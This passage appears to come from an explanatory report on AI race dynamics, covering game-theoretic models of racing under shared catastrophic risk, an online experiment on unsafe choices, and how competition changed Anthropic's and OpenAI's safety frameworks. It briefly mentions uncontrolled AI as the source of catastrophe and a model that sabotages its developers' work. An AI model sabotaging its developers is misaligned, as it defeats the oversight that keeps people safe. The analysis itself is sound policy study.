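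In this model, companies share their discoveries, so no company gains a lead. By contrast, disclosing how capable a company's systems are can make a race more dangerous. Real publication falls short of the sharing in the model because it comes late and companies keep some research secret. Foreign rivals can also read what they publish. The model counts only failures to control AI as catastrophes, so it omits the harm that malicious users might do with published findings.

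Restraint by one company reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than restraint by all three. If one company cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. Most of it comes from the restrained company's own systems. If the other two stayed at 50 percent, the risk would still fall to about 61 percent, so their response lowers it by only about four more percentage points.

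When one company holds back slightly, its rivals may not slow down at all. They slow a little if the prize is large compared with the business that each company keeps anyway, and speed up if it is small. The paper's main example falls exactly between these two cases, so rivals do not respond when a company holds back slightly.

### How far to trust the numbers

The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and reflect its judgement. The same example includes a regulatory regime that cuts the risk to 40 percent. The model treats that regime as a 12-month pause and derives from it how productive safety research must be. The 50 percent research share is also an assumption. The model adds an estimate of how much more slowly companies would go under a common rule, given that they race like this despite such danger.

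The contest's sensitivity to speed is also inferred rather than measured. It is the value that makes a 50 percent research share each company's best choice, given everything else in the model. Any other reason for haste is therefore counted as an effect of the contest. For example, managers might believe that the danger is far below 75 percent, or investors might want their money back sooner than the model's discount rate of 3 percent a year implies. By the model's formula, a discount rate of 33 percent a year would produce the same race without any contest. A common rule would then stretch the takeoff period to about 37 months instead of 69, and leave a 33 percent chance of catastrophe.

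The low discount rate also helps to explain why the joint pace is so slow, because discounting is the only drawback of delay that the companies count. Their payoffs leave out revenue from customers and the benefits that the public would get from better AI sooner, and counting these would favour less delay. They also leave out the public's losses in a catastrophe, which would favour more.

The long wait also depends on the assumption that safety research is equally useful at every stage. In the main example, a month of work on early, weak systems produces as much safety knowledge as a month on the strongest ones. If researchers can learn how to control very capable AI only by studying AI that is nearly as capable, waiting five years at a low level of capability would improve safety much less than the model predicts.

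The contest accounts for less of the gap when the danger is smaller. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the common rule lowers that risk to 3.8 percent. In this case, removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap if it is removed first, but only 20 percent if it is removed second. The average is 44 percent, so the hazard externality is the larger cause.

If the risk is below about 11.8 percent, no value of contest sensitivity makes the model reproduce the assumed race, because discounting and the externality alone push companies past a 50 percent research share. The paper cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates are 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates aren't directly comparable because they don't assume a full-speed takeoff, but someone who thought the risk in this scenario was that low couldn't use the model to attribute the race to the prize.

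The calibration also fails if the full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. A shorter takeoff concentrates the same risk in fewer months, so hurrying through avoids more exposure and the value of a month drops. A company whose rivals choose 50 percent would then do better by either almost stopping or going at full speed. The paper quotes median forecasts of 9 to 18 months for this stretch, so a takeoff this short is plausible. The companies could still race. With a nine-month takeoff and the contest sensitivity left at its original value, they race at 95 percent and finish in seven months, with a 77 percent chance of catastrophe.

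The direction of the model's results is much more reliable than the exact figures. In the model, companies that compete for a prize and share a danger go faster than they would if they chose a speed together. Whether a common rule would add 51 months or 19 months depends on values that nobody has measured.

### When firms race at a loss

Companies in this model never expect to lose by reaching the finish, because the worst outcome is that their stake falls to zero. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues allow for outcomes worse than zero, so firms with many competitors can end up racing at an expected loss.

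In their model, crowding shifts a fixed pool of resources from safety to speed, whereas in the model above each additional company brings its own computers and safety effort doesn't change.

They are also more hopeful about restraint by one firm. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, reports that if one firm can convincingly commit itself to caution, its competitors can be expected to slow down too, and everyone may gain. Rivals would have no reason to slow down if the firm could quietly speed up again. A government project that put safety before speed could have a similar effect on private competitors. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may sincerely want regulation even while spending billions on the race, because a rule that binds their rivals reduces their own pressure to move fast.

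*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first issued in December 2025, uses a shorter argument to conclude that players may race even when they expect a loss. Its model has two players, states such as the United States and China, at the moment when either could deploy AGI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deployment costs 10, that the system has an 80 percent chance of working safely, and that a catastrophe means a loss of 100 for each player. A working system is worth 30, all of which goes to the winner.

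A player that deploys has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −6. If its rival deploys instead, the player wins nothing and still faces the 20 percent risk, so its expected payoff is −20. It therefore deploys to take the smaller loss, although both players would get zero if neither deployed.

With a deployment cost *C*, a chance of success *q* and a catastrophic loss *L*, leading is better than following once the system is worth more than *C*/*q*, or 12.5 in the example. Deployment is profitable only above (*C* + (1 − *q*)*L*)/*q*, or 37.5. The paper calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Doubling *L* would leave the lower limit at 12.5 and raise the upper one to 62.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which players deploy at a loss. The paper's stated condition for the region to exist doesn't follow from its formulas, but when the loser gets nothing,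 the region exists whenever a costly catastrophe is possible.

The conclusion depends on each player comparing its own deployment with a rival's immediate deployment. Safety improves with time in this model, but the players never compare deploying now with both sides waiting for safety to improve. The paper discusses a RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) that starts before the race, when both sides can still choose restraint. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the loss from failure exceeds the advantage of going first. The paper responds that its own players are already racing and assume the rival will accelerate.

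Matters get worse when a player believes its own system is safer than its rival's. If a player in the example thinks that its system has an 80 percent chance of working and its rival's only 70 percent, it will deploy even if a working system is worth nothing, because it believes that deploying first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30 to 20 percent. The worse it expects the catastrophe to be, the stronger this motive becomes. A disaster that stops short of ruin might therefore speed up the race by convincing each side that it mustn't leave AGI to the other. By the same formula, a player that considers its rival safer has a reason to hold back, though the paper doesn't pursue that case.

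### Liability and sharing the prize

The preemption paper considers two ways to remove the reason for deploying early. One is a liability that falls only on the player that deploys. In the paper's example, each player loses 100 in a catastrophe, so the players' joint expected gain is positive only when a working system is worth more than 62.5. A liability of 200, twice one player's loss, would raise the deployment threshold to that value. A liability of 100 would raise it to 37.5, the top of the original suicide region.

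The paper acknowledges that no company or state could put up twice the cost of global ruin. It considers liability more practical for serious accidents that people would survive, and argues that smaller sums still help. It proposes collecting the money before deployment, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. In the paper's equations, the deployer pays only if its system fails, but in the written description it forfeits the money for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. The second version depends on how well the certifier can recognise a dangerous system, which the model doesn't cover.

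The other remedy is to give the loser part of the prize. In the example, a guaranteed share of 40 percent raises the deployment threshold to 62.5, as the liability of 200 did. The required share grows with the catastrophic loss and approaches one half, at which point being first brings no advantage. If the catastrophic loss were 1,000 instead of 100, the loser would need about 49 percent. This would be a large concession for a state that expects to win, since it would have to credibly promise its rival almost half of the gains.

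### Which assumptions drive the results

In all three models, actors who would all suffer in a catastrophe but compete for a prize develop or deploy AI sooner than they would jointly choose, and a rule or payment that changes everyone's incentives does more than good intentions. But the models' agreement is not independent confirmation, because each one assumes the prize and the shared danger.

The two models differ on whether greater danger makes anyone more careful, because they differ on whether one actor can lower the overall risk by holding back. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a company can lower the risk this way, so a more dangerous technology gives it more reason to slow down if its sensitivity to the prize stays the same. A player in the preemption model doesn't have this reason to slow down, because holding back wouldn't lower the overall risk. Among real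 companies, a clear leader probably has more power to lower the risk than one of five companies with similar systems.

The effect of the number of competitors is less settled than the first two models suggest. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. In this model, the danger arises as soon as there are two players, but adding more makes the contest less reckless. Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 model in which more firms mean more risk, so the opposite results reflect different assumptions about how competition creates danger. Justifying a policy of merging AI companies would require evidence about which assumptions fit the industry.

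## What people do when they fall behind in a race

The race models assume that players work out their best move and expect rivals to do the same. Real people may panic, copy each other or refuse to gamble. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people to play a small AI race online. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished.

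### The rules of the game

Each participant ran an imaginary company racing one other company for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6.

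The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever had more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2. Players who tied got 50 points each.

A player's risk of a setback was the share of their choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A setback wiped out everything the player had earned in the race, but only a winner or a tied player could suffer one. Losers kept their round payments no matter how often they had chosen Unsafe.

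An invented race with a 60 percent cap might go like this.

| Round | Player | Rival | Player's steps | Rival's steps | Player's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Unsafe | 1 | 1.5 | 0% |
| 2 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.5 | 2.5 | 30% |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 4 | 4 | 40% |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | 5 | 5 | 30% |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 6.5 | 6 | 36% |

If the race ends here, the player has 108.4 points and a 64 percent chance of keeping them, so the expected payoff is about 69. Choosing Safe in the last round would have led to a tie and 57 points, with a 24 percent risk of losing them, for an expected payoff of about 43. Under a 90 percent cap, the expected payoffs would be 50 for Unsafe and 36 for Safe. The last Unsafe move raises the expected payoff under either cap because the player wins the whole prize instead of half. Luck doesn't affect who wins, so the contest is as decisive as the one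 in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

### The predictions that failed

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely under the 90 percent cap than under the 60 percent cap. They also expected people's general taste for risk, measured by which of six gambles each person chose, to predict Unsafe choices.

Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time under both caps, and their choice of gamble did not reliably predict how they would race.

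The researchers added the 10 percent cap afterwards, because a revised model predicted a clearer difference at low risk. Unsafe play was indeed higher under that cap, at 64 percent, although one figure caption in the paper mistakenly reverses the comparison. The difference from each of the other groups is only just statistically significant. The low-risk group also played later, and 69 percent of its players came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of players in the 60 percent group. Once the analysis adjusts for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the difference could easily be due to chance.

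### What players reacted to

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. These exploratory results deserve less trust than tests of preregistered predictions, because anyone who makes enough comparisons will find some pattern by chance.

The clearest pattern is that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the fullest version of the main analysis, the coefficient for the rival's last move is 0.61, so an Unsafe move by the rival multiplies the odds that the player chooses Unsafe by *e*^0.61, or about 1.8. A player who would otherwise have been 50 percent likely to choose Unsafe becomes 65 percent likely to do so.

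That version also contains interaction terms, which let the effect of one factor depend on another. The figure of 1.8 therefore applies only to a player who chose Safe in the last round and is level with the rival. Adding the published coefficients gives the figures for other cases.

| Choices in the last round | Odds of Unsafe when level, relative to both Safe | Effect on those odds of being one step further ahead |
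|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 1 | × 0.74 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 1.8 | × 0.92 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 0.8 | × 1.19 |
| Both Unsafe | 2.3 | × 1.23 |

Being behind is associated with more Unsafe play in the first two rows and less in the last two. Even the effect in the first row is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out what the player did in round one. In a simpler version without interaction terms, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything. The paper's title therefore claims more than the data support. A better summary would be that players matched their rivals and that falling behind may have mattered in some situations.

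People who chose Unsafe in the first round were also more likely to choose it later. In the fullest version of the analysis, their odds of choosing it again were about 1.2 times those of other people, though this difference falls just short of statistical significance.

Winners had chosen Unsafe more often than losers because both players play the same number of rounds and each Unsafe choice adds half a step. These rules also make it hard to measure how being ahead or behind affects a player's choices. A player who is one step ahead has made two more Unsafe choices than the rival and will probably keep up the habit, which could hide a real tendency of laggards to take risks. An experimenter could separate the effect of position from that of habit by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

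The matching result is weaker in the preregistered regression, which gives each pair of players its own baseline level of Unsafe play. There, the coefficient for the rival's last move drops to 0.28, an odds ratio of about 1.3, and narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent matching may come from pairs who were reckless throughout. But two people who copy each other will also look like a reckless pair, so the baseline may absorb some real matching. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading any of these associations as causal, and the factors they tested explain only a little of the variation between decisions.

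### Strategies that spread by imitation

To interpret the results, the researchers adapted an evolutionary model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). In the model, a population of developers race in pairs and occasionally copy the strategy of someone who earns more. Successful strategies therefore spread without anyone having to calculate a best move. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are conditionally safe, which means they start with Safe and then repeat whatever their rival did last.

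Unsafe development is *s* times as fast as safe development, but a developer who is always unsafe loses everything with probability *p*. Suppose that the final prize, *B*, dwarfs all earnings along the way and that a safe developer needs *W* rounds to reach it. Two safe developers each earn *B*/2*W* per round. Two unsafe ones finish sooner and each expect (1 − *p*)*sB*/2*W*. Developers therefore do better if everybody is safe when

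*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

But an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Safe behaviour therefore spreads more easily than unsafe behaviour only when

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, these two risk levels are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, imitation leads developers to behave unsafely, although they would all earn more if they were all safe. Below 33 percent, they earn more by developing unsafely, but the model leaves out harm to the public, which might change this result. With more than two developers, the range between the limits widens until no level of risk is high enough for safe behaviour to spread. If the prize is very distant, developers can instead be more cautious than is good for them.

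Each of these zones contains one of the experiment's three caps. The game's payoffs shift the limits somewhat, but the model still suggests a sharp drop in Unsafe play between the 60 and 90 percent caps. The players showed no such drop.

The 2026 version adds a fourth strategy, which opens with Unsafe and then copies the rival. The always-safe strategy does badly against it. In a nine-round race under the 90 percent cap, a player who opens with Unsafe beats an always-safe rival by half a step at a risk of only 10 percent. That player expects about 99 points, compared with 59 if both had stayed safe.

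Conditional safety does better. A player who uses it against an always-unsafe rival falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there. Under the 90 percent cap, that player earns about 17 points on average without any risk, while the winner's expected score is 12. Losing on purpose earns more points in this case, but only because the rules spare losers from setbacks. A company that comes second would not be protected if the winner's system caused a disaster.

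When imitation is strong, the model predicts that always-unsafe players take over under the 10 percent cap, players who open with Unsafe and then copy under the 60 percent cap, and conditionally safe players under the 90 percent cap. It therefore predicts that unsafe play will be nearly universal in the first two groups and almost absent in the third. The observed rates were 64, 56 and 56 percent. To come close to the data, the researchers had to make imitation so weak that a player copies somebody who earns 50 points more only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. They also let players switch strategy at random 5 percent of the time. With so much noise, the population drifts towards an even mix of strategies, so matching three group medians is a weak test of the model.

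Results from the earlier models also differ on whether conditional safety helps. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) reports that adding conditional safety didn't change the dynamics or make outcomes safer. Its model had no players who start with Unsafe and then copy their opponent, so players who were always safe were less vulnerable. The model also let safe developers give up some of their own speed to slow down unsafe rivals or speed up safe ones. Slowing down unsafe rivals sometimes worked but could also suppress useful innovation, while speeding up safe developers did not.

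Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, varied which developers race against each other. Unsafe behaviour became much less common when a few developers had many connections and most had few, but it hardly changed when all developers were arranged on a regular grid. The finding suggests that regulators could concentrate on the best-connected developers, but it is hard to apply to a handful of frontier developers that all compete with one another.

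### Other contests

Every group in the AI race experiment faced a rival, so it can't measure the effect of competition. Some older experiments varied the amount of competition. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) ran tournaments in which the best strategy was always to take no risk. In the most competitive version, fewer than 10 percent of players followed it in the first rounds. Players took less risk when there were fewer contestants and when the experimenters stopped telling them what each round's winner had done. The winner's choice in one round strongly predicted how much risk the others took in the next, which makes the matching in the AI race experiment more believable.

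Spadoni and Potters (2018), in *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests*, compared contests between two players with contests among eight. They also compared a lottery, in which performance only improves a player's chances, with a contest that the best performer always wins. Players were especially likely to take risks when there were more of them and performance had more influence on who won. This agrees with the theoretical result that a more decisive race is generally more dangerous. Gürtler, Struth and Thon, in *Competition and Risk-Taking*, also find in a tournament model that more rivals lead to greater risks.

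Other kinds of competition can have the opposite effect. In *Do markets encourage risk-seeking behaviour?*, Mengel and Peeters isolated the effect of interacting in a market and found that it made people less willing to take risks. Such a market need not have a single large prize for whoever comes first.

The best evidence about falling behind comes from sport. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero studied professional weightlifters competing for large rewards and found that those just behind the leaders took the greatest risks. Weightlifters must announce a weight before they try to lift it, so the researchers could measure how much risk they chose separately from whether they succeeded. In an earlier version of the study, *Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments*, risk-taking increased from first place to sixth and then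 fell towards the bottom of the ranking, which suggests that competitors who are behind take more risks while they can still catch up.

*Risk-taking tournaments* (Nieken and Sliwka, 2010) reports a two-person experiment in which risk-taking also depended on the size of the lead and on the correlation between the two players' gambles. In the extreme case where both gambles must succeed or fail together, a leader can copy the laggard's gamble and stay ahead whatever happens.

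Patent race experiments seem to contradict this, because laggards often hold back. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* found that tied players put in the most effort, followed by leaders and then followers. *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2018) found that stronger competition raised research spending by level firms and lowered it for laggards, especially when little time was left. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) found that leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, contrary to the theory being tested.

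But these experiments measured effort, and a trailing player pays for effort whether or not they catch up. In the AI race game, recklessness hurt a trailing player only if they went on to win or tie. A losing company may therefore cut its research budget and its safety tests at the same time.

### From players to companies and states

In the AI race experiment, players endangered only themselves, so passing risk on to others can't explain why they chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. Competition might explain it, but Unsafe also paid more in every round, so some players may simply have preferred the higher payment. Measuring how much of the 56 percent is due to having a rival would require a comparison group of people who develop alone, with the same payments and risks and a fixed prize at the end.

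The players also knew exactly how likely a setback was. A frontier developer doesn't know the odds that its next system will cause a disaster, so optimism or fear can affect its judgement more. How people play for a £2 prize is also weak evidence of how they would make decisions involving billions of dollars or national security. Companies and states decide through managers, boards and officials, who may restrain an individual's urge to match a rival or add pressures of their own.

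Players tended to react to a rival's last move, and this result is the most likely to carry over to AI developers because it also appears in the older tournaments. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest using transparency, monitoring and credible commitments to weaken the pressure to match unsafe behaviour. But their players could already see each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk, and in Eriksen and Kvaløy's tournaments people took less risk when they could not see what the winner had done. If developers copy what they see, publicity may spread a rival's shortcuts as well as its precautions.

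## How competition changes decisions inside AI companies

Players in the AI race experiment chose between Safe and Unsafe with one click. A frontier developer makes that choice over months through many smaller decisions, such as when to start a test, how long it may run, and what happens if it isn't finished. Most of the people involved never ask whether the company as a whole is being careful. Since 2023, large developers have made some of these decisions in advance in safety frameworks. These are published rules on which dangers a developer tests for and what it does when an AI model reaches a danger level, and some of them now depend on what rivals do.

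### From training to launch

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic tested a new model thoroughly once it had about four times the effective computing power of the last model tested this way. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more computation. Six months of accumulated improvements in technique also triggered the tests. The testers looked for abilities such as helping a person with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, and Anthropic hoped to reach a decision within about a month.

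In a hypothetical case, a company following such a procedure finishes training a model on 1 March and plans six weeks of tests before a launch on 12 April. On 10 March a competitor announces a similar model for 29 March, and the managers decide to launch on the same day. The testers now have four weeks instead of six and will probably drop the slowest studies, even though nobody chose to reduce safety. Anthropic (2026), explaining a later version of its policy, says that it supported an extensive laboratory trial on biological risk, but that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

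When a company moves a launch forward and cuts testing from six weeks to four, the effect on its decision depends on whether it launches by default. Suppose the model has a dangerous ability that testers have a 10 percent chance of discovering in any given week. They find it 47 percent of the time in six weeks and 34 percent of the time in four. If the company launches unless somebody has found a danger, the earlier date raises the chance that it releases the dangerous model from 53 to 66 percent. If it launches only after the testers have made a good case that the model is safe, unfinished tests delay the launch instead.

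Under Version 2.2, testers had to show that a model was well short of the danger level. If they couldn't, Anthropic would treat the model as if it had reached that level and strengthen its safeguards.

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, people responsible for the business also decide whether test results are good enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, made that judgement. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and management decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

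A rival's launch can influence even honest people's judgments about safety. Anthropic reports a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but the tests don't establish that the risk is high. Careful people can interpret such results either way, so a launch date could affect which interpretation they choose. Anthropic says it added safeguards in these cases.

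A company whose safeguards aren't ready must also decide what to do in the meantime. Under Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic could block some answers, substitute a weaker model in one field, withdraw the model, delete its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or pause the training of stronger models. If several measures were safe enough, it would choose the one that changed least for customers. It expected to need the drastic options only rarely.

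A close rival increases the business risk of some of these options more than others. Blocking some answers about viruses loses few customers, while pausing training could lose the company its lead. An option may therefore stay in the policy long after people stop proposing it in meetings. In February 2026 Anthropic changed the policy as well.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023. The policy's central promise, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was that the rules "implicitly" required Anthropic to temporarily pause training whenever its progress outran its ability to follow its safety procedures.

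The policy contained an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace how this exception grew. In a footnote to the second version, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a danger level, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Its reasoning was that its own addition to the risk would then be small. In the same footnote, it promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation.

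Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) moved the explanation of how the policy depends on rivals from a footnote to an appendix. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps it there.

| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Security isn't ready for a stronger model | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | "we would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" |
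| A rival reaches a danger level without equivalent safeguards | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Anthropic keeps to its own plan; the stronger measures are recommendations for the whole industry |
| Anthropic is clearly ahead with a very capable model | No special rule | Anthropic delays until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
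| All rivals with very capable models have strong safeguards | No special rule | Anthropic matches or exceeds them, and delays if it must |

"ASL-3", the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, is a set of protections to stop non-state attackers from stealing a model and to prevent its use for weapons. Anthropic has had these protections in place since May 2025 and promises to maintain them whatever its rivals do. It added the sentence about considering a pause to the policy in April 2026, in a revision it described as mostly clarifications.

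Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and would lower them if rivals didn't adopt similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will raise them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

The strategies from the AI race experiment show why the starting point matters. Two players who copy each other's moves stay safe for the whole race if both open with Safe, and stay unsafe if both open with Unsafe. The second pair is just as willing to respond to a rival's restraint but never sees any. The comparison applies only to safeguards that Anthropic has yet to build, since it has not made its existing ones conditional.

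The default has also changed. Under Version 2.2, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only by deciding to do so, admitting it publicly and appealing to the government. Under Version 3.4, the stronger safeguards go unbuilt if Anthropic does nothing. Anthropic has kept one set of requirements, which applies when industry-wide risk is high and it wants to proceed because its own models add little to that risk. It must then describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument that its models add little risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, must both approve.

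So far, weaker promises haven't led to weaker protection in every area. Anthropic replaced some of its promises with nonbinding public goals. One goal was to become better than all the outsiders it pays at finding jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer forbidden requests. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

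### Was competition the reason?

Anthropic's stated reason for changing its policy resembles the reasoning in the race models. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen, so it changed its policy because of what it expected rivals to do.

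But Anthropic gave other reasons. It had found that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger level, which weakened its case for asking others to act. The American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And some safeguards Anthropic might need later looked impossible for one company to build, such as protection against the most capable state hackers. The RAND Corporation considers that protection currently impossible and likely to require help from national security agencies.

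A company without rivals would face that technical obstacle too, but it could wait for a solution, while a company with rivals has to decide whether to go on without one. The appendix on competitors is the best evidence that rivals changed the decision. In it, Anthropic promises to delay if it is clearly ahead, so by its own account the tests, the politics and the technical difficulty wouldn't rule out waiting. The appendix shows only Anthropic's stated reasoning, and a company may prefer to blame its rivals rather than the cost of a pause.

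Anthropic's critics have mostly attacked the broken promise rather than the reasoning for breaking it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider any safety commitment by an AI company worthless. The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure, which Mowshowitz calls an oversimplified but not wrong explanation.

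Karnofsky (2026), who led the development of the change at Anthropic, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise its main commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, but grants that people could easily have taken the policy for a binding promise. One reader called the change "massive" in an online discussion and objected that Anthropic could have written a conditional policy from the start if it had meant one.

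The wording of Version 2.2 partly supports both of them. The footnote about rivals is attached to a line on how Anthropic amends the policy, while the main text says without qualification that Anthropic "will pause". The footnote's placement matters for more than the question of good faith. An openly conditional promise gives rivals a reason to be careful, because their care leads Anthropic to be careful too, but a condition that few people notice can't have that effect.

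Williams and Freund initially reacted negatively to the new version but came to favor it. They think Anthropic would probably never have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also say the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a danger level, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. But they argue that an actual pause would have been a convincing warning to the world, and that a report in which Anthropic admits high risk while defending a launch won't have the same effect.

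Anthropic does sometimes accept a commercial loss for other reasons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited examples in October 2026, including refusing to sell to companies based in China and aggressively filtering biological requests. He was answering the critic Nathan Calvin, whose complaints included the new policy. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that such choices were costly, but thinks that in several cases other considerations left Anthropic little choice. The pledge to pause may have been especially vulnerable to competition, because the losses from a pause have no natural limit.

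### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

When OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, it added a clause about rivals. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

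OpenAI has since published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for legal purposes. It covers California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice, and describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's clause resembles the footnote in Anthropic's Version 2.2, but it applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system, while Anthropic could have acted when a rival was merely on track to build one. OpenAI also promises to remain more careful than the rival. Anthropic's footnote didn't require this, but Anthropic did promise to make the case for regulation to the US government.

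Critics of the 2025 revision focused on how little it specified. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because of how it treats the required level of assurance. If a company hasn't fixed how sure it must be, it can respond to time pressure by shortening its tests without breaking any rule. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that OpenAI no longer treats unknown dangers as a separate category and will instead revise the framework when they become known.

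Anthropic counts the frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind as early successes of its own policy, because both companies adopted broadly similar rules within months of the policy's first version. Williams and Freund report that eleven companies besides Anthropic had such frameworks by early 2026, and they fear that some will use Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as an excuse to weaken their own.

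### How one careless developer can lower everyone's standard

Suppose experts would rate three companies' safeguards against misuse 9, 8 and 3 out of 10. If the two more careful companies both have OpenAI's clause, each may lower its safeguards to just above the third company's level, say to 4. The clause sets a floor, but the floor depends on the least careful rival, so it falls if that company's safeguards later drop from 3 to 2.

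The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because each company that follows a careless one can truthfully report that it has hardly increased the risk. In a made-up example, one model without safeguards might create a 10 percent chance of a serious attack each year. A second such model would add only 1 percentage point, because attackers would already have what they needed, and a third would add half a point.

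The damage is hard to undo for the same reason. Once all three models are unguarded, the risk is 11.5 percent. If the first company restores its safeguards, attackers can use the other two models, and the risk falls only to 11 percent. A company that judges its safeguards by their marginal effect would have no more reason to restore them than it had to keep them. All three companies would have to act together to remove the danger.

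This argument is weaker for dangers that come from inside a company, such as a model that sabotages its developers' work. A second company with a poorly controlled model adds a separate danger, so it can't use a rival's recklessness to argue that its own makes no difference.

Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals also depends on the least careful one. It applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has very capable models, or is developing them, can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk. If four such competitors each had an independent 80 percent chance of meeting that standard, the chance that all four met it would be only 41 percent. A careful but secretive rival could also prevent the promise from taking effect, because Anthropic might not have strong evidence of its safety measures.

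Competition can also improve safeguards somewhat. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard a competitor introduces, if it can do so at comparable or lower cost, but it doesn't promise to delay a launch for it. Improvements that are quick to add can spread this way, while those that would take months probably won't.

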